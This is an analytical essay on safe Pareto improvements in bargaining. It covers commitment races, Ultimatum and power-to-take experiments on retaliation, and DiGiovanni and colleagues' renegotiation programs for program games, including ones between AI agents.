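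By the same reasoning, p has to be above 0.4² = 0.16 to deter Player 1 with three or four meetings left, above 0.4³ = 0.064 with five or six left, and so on. If p is only 1%, everyone chooses the SPI until ten meetings remain. A calm Player 2 therefore benefits from a vengeful reputation for most of the series without having to cancel anything.

This argument can work even if the initial doubt is very small, but only when there are many meetings and people remember the earlier ones. It hardly applies to two countries that quarrel once over a desert, unless other neighbours are watching.

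### Racing to commit

So far, Player 2 has set his policy before Player 1 decides. But she might commit before she hears of it, or commit to slot 1 whatever he threatens. Schelling noted that a threat works only if its target hears of it, so someone who can't receive messages may be better off than someone who can.

If Player 2 knows that Player 1 will ignore his threats, he has no reason to make them. His policy can't deter her (d is 0), so he would only lose the 1 he could have had by turning up. But if he has visibly fixed his policy first, she gets 0 by insisting on slot 1. Each player would therefore prefer to commit while the other can still choose.

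Neither player can avoid this problem by adding more conditions. Player 2 can promise to punish people who ignore threats, and Player 1 can promise to ignore that threat too. If both keep their promises, Player 1 insists on slot 1, Player 2 cancels, and they both get 0.

Player 2 is worse off if neither player can see what the other has done before choosing. In the table above, planning to cancel never gives him more than planning to come anyway, and it gives him less if Player 1 binds herself. A commitment she doesn't know about can't deter her, so he is better protected by one she could have predicted.

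Kokotajlo's post describes the general problem as a *commitment race*. Agents who choose by consequences want to commit as early as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous. A race is especially dangerous if both players can make greedy commitments. Suppose each player can either bind an assistant to their own favourite slot or wait. If both wait, they adopt the SPI with slot 3 as the fallback. If only one waits, that player sees the other's commitment and gives way.

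| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Binds himself to slot 2 | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Binds herself to slot 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Waits** | 1, 3 | 1.8, 1.8 |

This is a game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each player commits with probability 6/11, so both commit about 30% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 15/11, or about 1.36. They would get 1.6 each by default, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

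The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example in its research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. A waiting period before commitments become binding would let them discover the clash in time, but they would still have to settle which one should back down.

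Better verification doesn't clearly help Player 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that aggressive commitments may become more attractive if others can see that they are genuine. Better verification would also let Player 1 see that Player 2's policy of retaliation is genuine. Which player benefits depends mainly on who has already committed when the other looks.

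A hot temper has an advantage here over a deliberate commitment. If Player 2 has been hot-tempered since childhood, Player 1 can't commit first. She might also know of his reputation long before they meet. If he has no such temper or reputation, and has made no earlier commitment that she can see, she has little reason to think that q is above 0.4. She may then do best to bind herself, and the argument from retaliation gives her no reason to respect the constraint.

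Hurrying also makes it harder for Player 2 to design a policy that accepts SPIs and punishes other commitments, since he has to work out how to tell them apart. In a race he might settle for a cruder policy, such as cancelling any meeting that his assistant hasn't freely negotiated. That would deter Player 1 from binding herself to slot 1, but he would also cancel when she offered slot 3 as a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that hasty commitments could rule out SPIs in this way.

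It isn't yet clear how much the order of commitments matters for SPIs in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can each prefer to use SPIs, but they assume that the players commit simultaneously and don't expect punishment of a certain kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, though it hasn't yet checked this precisely. If it is harder to give the other player an incentive to use SPIs after one player has committed, a player who wants an SPI might lose the chance by waiting, so she too would have a reason to commit early.

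## Do people retaliate when someone gains at their expense?

Player 1 has a selfish reason not to make Player 2 worse off if Player 2 would retaliate at his own expense. Oesterheld and Conitzer think many people would do this, and cite experiments with the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, but if he refuses, neither gets anything.

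A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. But in experiments, proposers often offer half the money, and many responders refuse low offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe what provokes retaliation in two ways. In one passage, people retaliate against a commitment that forces an unfair payoff on them, and in another, against one that clearly leaves them worse off. A greedy commitment will often do both. But someone can get an unfair share of a gain without losing anything, and someone who had more than his fair share can lose some of it and still have a fair share. The non-worsening constraint protects Player 2 only from doing worse than the default. Retaliation justifies the constraint only if enough people punish such losses to worry Player 1.

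### How often do responders refuse?

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of the offers. The sums were mostly small, with a median of $10.

Responders refuse more often as the offered share falls, so the refusal rate would be higher if proposers were greedier. Proposers who try to keep more than 80% tend to be refused so often that they would earn more by asking for less.

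Responders care a lot about the share itself. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that offering one more percentage point of the sum reduces refusals by as much as making the sum 48% larger. For an offer of $4 out of $10, raising the share to 41% adds 10 cents, while enlarging the sum by 48% at the same share adds $1.92.

Proposers in the Ultimatum game may be generous because they are kind or because they fear being refused. Comparing it with the dictator game, in which the other player has to take whatever he is given, helps separate these motives. Carpenter and colleagues (2005) ran both games with $10 and with $100. With $10, people gave away an average of 45% in the Ultimatum game and 33% in the dictator game. With $100, they gave away 41% and 25%. The figures are rough because each group had only about 20 proposers, but they suggest that people give partly out of kindness and partly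 because the other player can refuse. The retaliation argument attributes the second motive to Player 1.

### When refusing is expensive

Refusing a two-dollar offer costs the responder little, so people may be less willing to refuse when more money is at stake. Most experiments with larger sums have found that refusals become only a little less common, but few of the offers in those experiments were low. In Carpenter and colleagues' $100 game, for example, responders refused one offer out of 20, and it was the lowest one ($10).

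Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) dealt with this problem in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* by wording the instructions to encourage low offers. They ran the experiment in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-eastern India, with sums from 20 rupees (worth 1.6 hours of work) to 20,000 rupees (1,600 hours). The median offer was 20% of the sum.

Andersen and colleagues found that responders refused offers of the same percentage less often when more money was at stake, and hardly ever refused at the highest stakes. According to a blog summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, and one offer out of 24 when it was about a year's income. With only 24 offers, the true rate could still be as high as 20% or so. A responder who refused an offer of 20% of the largest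 sum gave up the equivalent of 320 hours of work.

We can compare these rates with the Scheduling Game if we treat its payoffs as money. By binding herself to slot 1, Player 1 leaves Player 2 with 1 out of a total of 4, or 25%, which is slightly more than the villagers' median offer. She would get 1.8 from the SPI with slot 3 as the fallback, so she should be deterred from binding herself only if he is more than 40% likely to cancel. If he cancels a quarter of the time, she expects 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 from binding herself, and if he cancels one time in 24, she expects about 2.9.

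So if Player 2 is like these responders, Player 1 should bind herself when a month's income is at stake, unless the refusal rate at those stakes was well above a quarter. The case for binding herself is even clearer when a year's income is at stake. The comparison would be misleading if people retaliate more readily for losing something than for being offered too little.

### Some people don't refuse at all

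How people respond also depends on who they are. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the Ultimatum game with villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with students at Emory University in Atlanta. The villagers were much less willing than the students to punish, and most villagers accepted offers of zero. By contrast, about 90% of Kenyan farmers would refuse an offer of 20%, though only about 4% would refuse 40%, according to CORE Econ's economics textbook section *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*

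These differences are hard to predict from other facts about a country. Oosterbeek and colleagues found more refusals in Asia than in the United States, and fewer in the western United States than in the east. But a country's income, inequality, individualism and level of trust didn't explain how often its responders refused. Proposers offered less in countries where people respect authority more, perhaps because they expected deference, but responders there weren't clearly more willing to accept a given offer.

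Player 1's decision depends on how likely this particular Player 2 is to retaliate, so an average over 25 countries doesn't help her much if he might be a Yasawan or a Kenyan farmer.

### Do people punish losses or unequal shares?

The Ultimatum game is strange evidence for the non-worsening constraint, because the responder starts with nothing to lose. If he accepts 1 out of 4, he is better off by 1. When he refuses, he seems to be punishing the proposer for keeping too much.

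Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an equal split is also the symmetric equilibrium of the version of the game in which both players move at the same time. If we treat that version as the default, the responder could have expected half the money, and the proposer has used her first move to push him below it. By rejecting her offer, he would then be punishing her for a loss after all. But this default is itself an equal split, so we can't tell whether he objects to getting less than the default or less than half.

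In Bosman and van Winden (2002), *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*, people could lose money they already had. Two players first earned the same income by doing a computer task. One then decided what percentage of the other's income to take. The other could respond only by destroying some or all of his own income before the transfer, which left less to take.

Suppose that the responder has earned 4 and the other player decides to take 75% of it. If he lets her, he keeps 1 and she gains 3. If he destroys everything, he keeps nothing and she gains nothing. These are the payoffs that Player 2 faces when Player 1 has bound herself to slot 1, and the ones a responder faces when he is offered 1 out of 4. The three situations differ in where he starts:

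| Situation | What Player 2 would otherwise have | If he gives in, she gains and he keeps | If he retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer of 1 out of 4 | 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Power-to-take game, 75% of his income of 4 | 4 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Scheduling Game, Player 1 bound to slot 1 | 1, 3 or 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Some responders in the power-to-take game destroyed their own income. Bosman and van Winden asked responders how they felt, and found that higher take rates made them more irritated, contemptuous and envious. Irritation and contempt led some to punish. Responders destroyed either nothing or everything, although they could have chosen any amount in between. If angry people tend to behave like this, Player 1 shouldn't count on Player 2 choosing a milder response.

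The responder also loses less by retaliating when the other player takes a larger share of his income. If she takes a share t, each unit he destroys lowers his payoff by 1 − t and hers by t. To lower her payoff by 1, he therefore loses 4 at a take rate of 20%, 1 at 50%, and a third at 75%. So he would have more reason to punish a higher take rate even if it made him no angrier.

The power-to-take game shows that people will retaliate when somebody takes what they have. But the players start with equal incomes, so taking anything from the responder leaves him with less than his default and less than the other player. The game therefore can't show whether people mind the loss or the inequality.

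To separate the two motives, we would have to let the players start with unequal incomes. Suppose the responder has earned 14 and the other player has earned 6. The other player takes 4 from the responder, leaving them with 10 each. If the responder destroys his income, he can't be objecting to an unequal outcome, so he must be defending what he had.

In the Scheduling Game, if Player 2 punishes only losses, he will object when Player 1 imposes a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, because it might move him from slot 2 to slot 1. If he punishes only unequal shares, he may accept the coin toss, although it isn't an SPI. But he may object when Player 1 turns each mismatch into slot 1, which is an SPI, because she gains 3 and he gains only 1 whenever the change makes a difference. Punishing only unequal shares would therefore mean demanding more than the non-worsening constraint in some cases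 and less in others.

When players have to divide a loss of money or time instead of a gain, responders insist on significantly better terms. This is some evidence that people judge an arrangement partly by how it compares with where they started, and not only by how it divides the total. It doesn't show whether they would punish a loss that made the outcome more equal.

People sometimes refuse offers that are neither greedy nor harmful to them. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ suggests that they disliked inequality even when it benefited them, or didn't want to owe a favour that would be hard to return. People like this might turn down even an SPI that Player 1 thought generous.

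### What else could she have done?

A responder may also consider how the offer came about. Bosman and van Winden describe an experiment by Blount (1995) in which another player chose some of the low offers and a computer picked others at random. Responders refused low offers more often when a player had chosen them. If responders had cared only about how much money each player ended up with, the source of the offer wouldn't have mattered.

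In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested an offer that gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. How often responders refused it depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Keeping 8 looks greedy if she could have chosen 5 each, but much less so if her only other choice was to keep all 10.

Falk and colleagues conclude that a dislike of unequal payoffs can't fully explain why people punish, though it probably plays some part. A theory in which people punish only losses relative to a fixed default has the same problem, because a given offer leaves the responder equally far above or below the default whatever else the proposer could have done.

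This may help the case for SPIs. Player 2 might forgive Player 1 for insisting on slot 1 if she had no other way to arrange the meeting. But if he knows that she could have made slot 3 the fallback, her decision to bind herself looks worse, and he may be more likely to cancel. So the chance of retaliation would depend partly on whether an SPI was available and whether he knew about it.

Player 2's reaction may also depend on what Player 1 knew. Bosman and van Winden describe another experiment, by Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in which responders refused more offers when the proposer knew how much they would get by refusing. Pillutla and Murnighan argued that a low offer hurts people's pride and makes them angry if they think it was intentional. Even if Player 2 can't check whether he has lost anything, he can see that Player 1 was willing to let him lose, and that may be enough to anger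 him.

A player's expectations seem to matter too. In the power-to-take game, responders' expectations about the take rate affected how likely they were to punish, though not how strongly they felt. Bosman and van Winden think social norms explain this, because norms affect whether people act on their anger. If people judge their treatment by what they expected, their benchmark is closer to the default than an equal split would be. But two players can expect very different things from the same game. Bosman and van Winden also asked about expectations only after responders knew the take rate, so some may have adjusted their answers.

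### Retaliating through a representative

In the experiments so far, the person who got angry could usually act on it straight away. Player 2, however, may have left the decision to a representative. Bobbesia's representative, Bob, only follows his instructions, so he won't take offence on Bobbesia's behalf. If Bobbesia's parliament wants him to retaliate, it has to say so in his instructions, possibly before it knows what Aliceland has done.

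In some Ultimatum experiments, the responder names the lowest offer he will accept before he sees the actual offer. The experimenter then accepts or refuses for him, much as a representative would. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that refusals were about 13 percentage points more common with this approach, called the strategy method, after allowing for differences in the offers and the size of the sum. Perhaps people are stricter when they set a rule than when they respond to an actual offer.

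This is mildly encouraging for a Player 2 who wants to deter Player 1 by giving his assistant a policy in advance. But the comparison is across experiments that may have differed in other ways. Also, a minimum can't deter a proposer who hasn't seen it, so the comparison gives some evidence of how willing people are to refuse, but none of how Player 1 would respond if she could read the instructions.

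Delegation may also change how Player 2 sees Player 1. If her assistant insists on slot 1 after she has told it only to do its best, he might blame the assistant or bad luck, just as Blount's responders were more tolerant of a random computer. He can't blame either for a public order to go to slot 1 and stay there, because Player 1 chose it. The SPI needs an order that is just as deliberate. Player 2 might therefore judge her instructions more harshly than ordinary hard bargaining, which makes it more important that he can tell an SPI order from an order to take slot 1.

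### From students to countries

Almost two thirds of the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected came from groups made up mainly of economics and business students, but that doesn't seem to have affected how often people refused. A more serious limitation is that the results cover only individuals dealing with strangers, because Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments in which groups made the decisions and one in which players knew each other's names.

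States and firms differ from these individuals in ways that could make retaliation more or less likely. A war costs far more than a year's income, so if the pattern in Meghalaya continues at higher stakes, anger alone will rarely start one. But the villagers were deciding about their own money, while a minister who rejects a humiliating treaty or a manager who walks away from an insulting merger may personally lose very little. Retaliating could also be worthwhile to protect a reputation, even if nobody is angry.

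We can learn even less about software agents from these experiments. An agent that simply maximises its owner's payoff from the meeting will turn up in slot 1, even if a person would find that insulting. Another agent could refuse whatever the stakes, because its owner had told it to. If Player 1 can read the agent's code, she can work out what it will do without an average from human experiments. If she can't read it, the experiments help her only indirectly, as evidence about what instructions an owner who resents being exploited might have given it.

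## Can the constraint be justified for players who do have probabilities?

Player 1 can't learn what a particular program will do from experiments with people, but in a program game her own program can read Player 2's. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this to argue that players who maximise expected utility will choose to use SPIs. These players assign probabilities to what the other might do, though the probabilities may be badly wrong.

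### Best responses to mistaken beliefs

Players who misjudge each other may not end up in a Nash equilibrium, so DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weaker concept called *subjective equilibrium*. Player 1 has a belief β₁, which gives a probability to each program that Player 2 might submit. She submits the program p₁ with the highest expected payoff

E[U₁(p₁, p₂)], where p₂ follows β₁,

and Player 2 does the same with his own belief. Neither belief has to be right. The earlier pair of programs that missed each other, "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", can therefore form a subjective equilibrium.

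Kalai and Lehrer (1995) introduced the idea in *Subjective games and equilibria* to analyse players without objective knowledge of the game or of their opponents' strategies. For repeated games, their *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* also requires that what happens fit what each player expected, so that keeping statistics would only confirm the players' beliefs. If the players can also observe each other's moves, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A player who submits a program only once gets no such feedback, and DiGiovanni and colleagues don't require her belief to fit what happens.

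Without this requirement, players with suitable beliefs could do many different things in a subjective equilibrium, so showing that they sometimes use SPIs would mean little. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that whatever program a player is considering, she can do at least as well with a version of it that renegotiates, given any belief that satisfies one assumption.

### How a renegotiation program runs

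A *renegotiation function*, rn, names a replacement for each outcome of the game. For every outcome a, it must satisfy

u₁(rn(a)) ≥ u₁(a) and u₂(rn(a)) ≥ u₂(a),

and for at least one outcome, the replacement must be strictly better for somebody. One such function for the Scheduling Game replaces every mismatch with a meeting in slot 3 and leaves everything else alone.

A renegotiation program consists of a renegotiation function and an ordinary program, which serves as its default. Player 1's program runs like this:

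1. It checks whether Player 2's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, Player 1's program runs its default against Player 2's program and stops there.
2. If it is, Player 1's program works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It compares the replacements that the two functions name for this default outcome.
4. If they name the same replacement, it plays Player 1's part in that replacement.
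5. If they name different ones, it plays Player 1's part in the default outcome.

The functions have to give the same replacement only for the outcome that has actually come up, and could differ on every other outcome without affecting the result.

Suppose Player 1 is considering the program "always slot 1". The next table compares it with a renegotiation program that has "always slot 1" as its default and names slot 3 after a mismatch. The assumption is that any program that doesn't renegotiate responds to both of her programs in the same way.

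| Player 2's program | Against "always slot 1" | Against the version that renegotiates |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to slot 1, doesn't renegotiate | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Goes to slot 2, doesn't renegotiate | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Goes to slot 2 by default, names slot 2 after a mismatch | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Goes to slot 2 by default, names slot 3 after a mismatch | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gains 1 in the last row and loses nothing in the others.

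### The case for renegotiating

Proposition 1 of DiGiovanni and colleagues is that the players make an SPI if they both turn their programs into renegotiation programs with the same function. This follows directly from the definitions, since the function never returns a replacement that is worse for either player. But the proposition compares both players making the change with neither making it, and Player 1 controls only her own program. She might worry that her willingness to settle for slot 3 would make Player 2 less willing to give way.

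DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the players are certain renegotiation won't be punished. The assumption has two parts, which concern programs that don't end up renegotiating with each other:

- Any program that Player 1 thinks Player 2 might submit treats her renegotiation program exactly as it would treat her default program alone.
- If her default program is one she would submit in a subjective equilibrium, it treats his renegotiation program exactly as it would treat his default program alone.

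They think this is plausible because a renegotiation program acts just as its default would against a program that doesn't renegotiate. The other player therefore seems to have no reason to treat the renegotiation program differently from its default.

Under this assumption, Proposition 2 shows that for any subjective equilibrium in which some player doesn't renegotiate, there is another, with the same beliefs, in which every player does. In this new equilibrium, players who were already renegotiating keep their programs, and each of the others uses a renegotiation program with their old program as its default.

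To prove this for Player 1, let p be her old program. There are three possibilities for Player 2:

- *He doesn't renegotiate.* Her new program runs p, and by the first part of the assumption his program treats her as it would have before. Her payoff is unchanged.
- *He renegotiates but names a different replacement.* Both programs play the default outcome. By the second part of the assumption, p would have led to the same outcome if she had submitted it alone, so her payoff is again unchanged.
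- *He renegotiates and names the same replacement.* She gets the replacement instead of the default outcome, so she does at least as well as she would have with p.

Since she never does worse, her expected payoff can't be lower, whatever probabilities she gives to the programs she considers possible. A player under Knightian uncertainty could reason in the same way if she could rule out punishment, so the proof depends mainly on the player's belief about punishment rather than on her probabilities.

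The proof shows only that she does at least as well by renegotiating, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that she renegotiates whenever it makes no difference to her expected payoff. Without this tie-breaking assumption, two players who are each sure that the other won't renegotiate, for example, would see no gain in renegotiating, and might both submit ordinary programs and end up with a mismatch. If a player sees even a small chance that renegotiating would repair a mismatch, she strictly prefers to renegotiate, and the assumption is unnecessary. But if renegotiation programs were slightly harder to write, a player who expected no benefit would stick with an ordinary program.

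Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee that renegotiation will succeed. If Player 1 names slot 1 after a mismatch and Player 2 names slot 2, they still get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore construct more elaborate programs that specify sets of acceptable outcomes. Under further assumptions, these programs guarantee each player a minimum payoff called the Pareto meet minimum.

### Where the constraint comes from

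The definition of a renegotiation function includes the non-worsening constraint, because it requires u₂(rn(a)) ≥ u₂(a). DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume the constraint rather than derive it from Player 1's interests. To prove that renegotiating doesn't hurt her, they use only the inequality for her own payoff. They need the constraint on Player 2's payoff only to prove the same for Player 2.

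Relaxing the definition shows why she might accept the constraint anyway. Suppose her function could also replace slot 2 with slot 1, so that she would gain 2 and he would lose 2. If the default outcome is slot 2, her program gives slot 1 as the replacement, and his gives slot 2 because he has no reason to agree to the change. Since the replacements differ, they meet in slot 2, just as if she had never asked for slot 1.

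The other player loses nothing by refusing a replacement, because a disagreement restores the default outcome. A selfish proposer respects the constraint only if he has a veto and using it returns them both to the default, and here both conditions hold. He can also enforce the stricter, ex post version of the constraint. The programs compute the default outcome before they compare replacements, so he can refuse any replacement that is worse for him than that particular outcome. If he looks after his own interests, the proposer therefore gains nothing by including a greedy replacement and loses nothing by leaving it out.

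DiGiovanni and colleagues don't make this argument, which is an interpretation of the construction. The argument also depends on the programs comparing one outcome at a time. If Player 1 could offer slot 3 after a mismatch only as a package with an occasional move from slot 2 to slot 1, Player 2 would again judge the offer by his average payoff and might accept it even though it violates the constraint.

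The veto also protects him only from the renegotiation. Player 1 still chooses her default program, which can be "always slot 1".

### How much punishment could she tolerate?

Suppose Player 1 demands slot 1 by default. She thinks Player 2 will yield with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 will insist on slot 2 but accept slot 3 if she is willing to renegotiate.

| Player 2's program | Probability | She gets from "always slot 1" | She gets if she renegotiates |
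|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Insists on slot 2 but accepts slot 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **2.4** | **2.6** |

Now suppose that a share x of the players who would have yielded refuse to yield to her because she renegotiates, and refuse to renegotiate as well. She gets 0 from them instead of 3, so her expected payoff from renegotiating is

0.8 × (1 − x) × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 − 2.4x.

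This is below 2.4 if x is above 1/12. So she doesn't need the certainty that Proposition 2 requires, that nobody will punish her, but if more than about 8% of the yielding players would punish her, she should submit "always slot 1" instead.

The more confident she is that he will yield, the less punishment she can tolerate. If she thinks he will yield with probability y, renegotiating gains her 1 − y from the players who insist and loses her 3xy from those who punish her. It raises her expected payoff only if

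x < (1 − y) / 3y.

If y is 0.5, she can tolerate punishment from up to a third of the players who would have yielded. If y is 0.95, the limit is less than 2%. This weakens one of the main attractions of SPIs, that even a player who expects to win has no reason to refuse one. She still has none if renegotiating can't affect whether she wins, but if it can, she has a lot to lose.

### Would anyone punish her?

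Player 2 would have to hurt himself to punish her, because he gets 1 if he yields and 0 if he neither yields nor renegotiates.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explains the assumption in everyday terms, using a version of the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia. The countries bargain over territory worth 100, and each expects to lose 50 if they go to war. Each can propose a milder outcome to replace the war, which takes effect only if the other proposes the same one. If Aliceland makes a proposal but bargains as before, either the countries reach a deal and the proposal makes no difference, or they fail to reach one and are both better off than at war.

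This argument works only if Bobbesia also bargains as before. Aliceland can partly protect itself by withdrawing its proposal if it makes Bobbesia more demanding. But Aliceland must also believe that if Bobbesia isn't willing to bargain as before, it will act as it would have without the proposal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda distinguishes two ways offering an SPI might make the other player bargain harder. He might accept the SPI and use it as a safety net while he demands more, or he might reject the SPI and demand more anyway.

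Renegotiation programs prevent Player 2 from using the SPI as a safety net. Suppose he would have yielded to "always slot 1", but wants to insist on slot 2 when he sees that Player 1 will settle for slot 3. If this worked, he would lose nothing, because slots 1 and 3 are both worth 1 to him. Player 1 would get 1 instead of 3, and renegotiating would be a mistake for her if more than 1/8 of the players who would have yielded did this.

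But it doesn't work, because his program has to fit the template. Both programs find the default outcome by running his default against hers, so if his default yields to "always slot 1", it yields here too. A program that is tougher on renegotiators than on their defaults isn't a renegotiation program, and hers would never offer it slot 3. As the Center on Long-Term Risk puts it, bargaining harder would disqualify him from the fallback and so defeat its own purpose.

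This doesn't stop a player from rejecting the SPI altogether. To exclude that case, DiGiovanni and colleagues need their assumption about beliefs. They called it mild, and so did the Center on Long-Term Risk in its 2024 summary of their work. But the 2026 agenda includes it among the conditions the Center wants to relax or understand better.

The assumption doesn't conflict with the argument from retaliation. Player 2 may cancel the meeting when he sees "always slot 1", as long as he responds in the same way to a renegotiation program with that default. If he responds more kindly to the renegotiation program, this violates the assumption as stated but gives Player 1 another reason to renegotiate. A problem arises only if he is harsher to her because she renegotiates, and he has little reason to be angry, since she has only added an offer he can refuse.

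However, he could punish her without being angry. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example of a failed meeting, Player 1 expects a program that yields only to the exact text "always slot 1". Taken literally, this program breaks the assumption, because a renegotiation program has a different text even if its default is "always slot 1". Player 2's program would then go to slot 2, and the players would miss each other. If all the players who yield have written programs like this, x is 1 and Player 1 expects only 0.2 from renegotiating.

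Player 2 could avoid this accident by submitting a renegotiation program with the same program as its default. His default would then read hers, find the text it was looking for, and go to slot 1. But he has to think of this before he submits his program.

He also has a reason not to yield more freely. If he yielded to any program that seemed firm enough, more people would find it worthwhile to be firm with him. And he might reasonably suspect that a program with a fallback is less firm than one without.

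### Judging players by a label

The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the related objection that players may respond to coarse facts about each other, such as whether the other player uses SPIs at all. The assumption requires Player 2 to ignore that fact and respond to Player 1's default program. But a player who adjusts his demands to every detail of the other player's program may be easy to exploit, so Player 2 might prefer to ignore most of the details.

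For example, suppose Player 2 knows only that the other player renegotiates. He thinks that a share s of such players have defaults that will give way if he insists on slot 2, and that the rest will insist on slot 1. If he yields, he gets 1 from everybody. If he insists and refuses to renegotiate, he gets 3 from those who give way and 0 from the rest. Insisting is better for him if

3s > 1,

that is, if he thinks more than a third of them will give way. He then has a selfish reason to be tough on all of them, including a Player 1 whose default is firm. He would do better still by reading her default and yielding only to the firm ones, but that is just the kind of flexibility that a firm player can exploit.

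He might have some reason to think that players who renegotiate are more likely to yield. A player who is almost certain that others will yield gains very little from a fallback, so those who adopt one may be less certain of this. DiGiovanni and colleagues raise a similar possibility for players who move in sequence, where the first player's decision to renegotiate could reveal private information to the second.

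But if everybody renegotiated, as Proposition 2 and the tie-breaking assumption predict, he would learn nothing from the label. If he insisted on slot 2 against everyone who renegotiates, he would be insisting against everyone. A Player 1 who expected this would lower y, her probability that he yields, whether or not she planned to renegotiate. The label is most dangerous to her when only some players renegotiate and the others take it as a sign of a soft opponent. So the assumption may hold once everyone renegotiates but fail for the first players to try it.

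A second criticism concerns the programs that name sets of acceptable outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues have each player add a fallback to her set, and assume that the other player won't respond by narrowing his set to her disadvantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks this construction needs reworking, because each player offers the fallback to any opponent who uses a program of this type. An opponent can therefore demand more in the renegotiation with little to lose. Offering the fallback only to opponents who don't demand more seems to solve the problem, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

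### What the players must know about each other

Player 1's choice of program can't influence Player 2's, because they submit their programs at the same time. Her choice might still be evidence about his. If they reason alike, her decision to renegotiate suggests that he is renegotiating too, and that he may have chosen a bolder default because he expects a fallback.

Suppose this lowers her probability that he yields from 0.8 to y, and that he otherwise insists on slot 2 and accepts slot 3. She then expects 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y from renegotiating, which is less than the 2.4 from "always slot 1" if y is below 0.7. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 summary excludes this reasoning. Each player must either think that her own commitment is negligible evidence about the other's, or ignore such evidence, as a causal decision theorist would. (Causal decision theorists judge an option only by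 what it would bring about.)

If Player 1 commits first, the influence is direct, because Player 2 can read her program before he writes his own and may respond to the fact that she renegotiates. The Center's agenda also covers AI systems that could respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. Such systems might treat two identical programs differently if they were submitted for different reasons, and it would then no longer be enough for Player 1 to show that her default was as firm as before.

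Player 1 also has to know Player 2's default, even though nobody will play the defaults if the renegotiation succeeds. Her program must run his default against hers to work out the default outcome. If she couldn't check his default, he could claim that he would have insisted on slot 2 when he would really have yielded, and the template would no longer stop him from using slot 3 as a safety net.

Software can meet this condition if its source code is open and is the code that will run. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players can read each other's code precisely and recognise programs that fit the template. They also assume that the players know each other's payoffs and have already agreed to take part in the program game.

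The condition is harder to meet outside software. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could write bills that bind them only if other countries pass certain bills. Everyone could read such a bill, but they couldn't tell from it what the country would have demanded if it hadn't been counting on the others to renegotiate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If a player gives her representative a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, others might only have to verify that the representative has the new goal, not how it would have behaved otherwise. But this arguably works only if she does this before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise she could make bold demands first, knowing that any threats they provoked would be aimed at something she doesn't care about.

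## Is leaving the other player no worse off enough?

Every SPI satisfies the non-worsening constraint, but Player 2 may still have a selfish reason to refuse one. He may be holding out for a different SPI that gives him more. He may also suspect that Player 1 has raised her demands because she is counting on the SPI, which would mean the default has already become worse for him.

### Three ways to repair a mismatch

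In the Scheduling Game, the players can replace a mismatch with slot 1, slot 2 or slot 3. A mismatch gives them (0, 0), and the replacements give them (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), so all three are SPIs. Player 1 wants slot 1, and Player 2 wants slot 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of settling on one SPI the *SPI selection problem*. They extend the Demand Game by giving each representative a second way to demand the desert without an army. If both use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Both countries prefer this to war, so an SPI could replace war with it. But this SPI is better for Aliceland and worse for Bobbesia than the one with the harmless clash.

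A player may not even know which SPI she prefers. If one mostly improves on war and another mostly improves on the other three outcomes, she has to know how likely war is before she can compare them. SPIs were supposed to let her do without such probabilities.

Renegotiation programs may change the problem very little. They adopt a replacement only if both programs name the same one. After a mismatch, the players get (3, 1) if both programs name slot 1, (1, 3) if both name slot 2, (1, 1) if both name slot 3, and (0, 0) if they name different slots. This is the Scheduling Game again, so the players have added a second round that matters only if the first one fails.

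Player 2 can turn down the repair that Player 1 wants without being angry or envious. Suppose that after a mismatch, he thinks she will name slot 2 with probability p and slot 1 otherwise. Naming slot 2 gives him 3p on average, and naming slot 1 gives him 1 − p, so he should name slot 2 if p is above 1/4. If she has the corresponding belief about him, they name different slots and still fail to coordinate.

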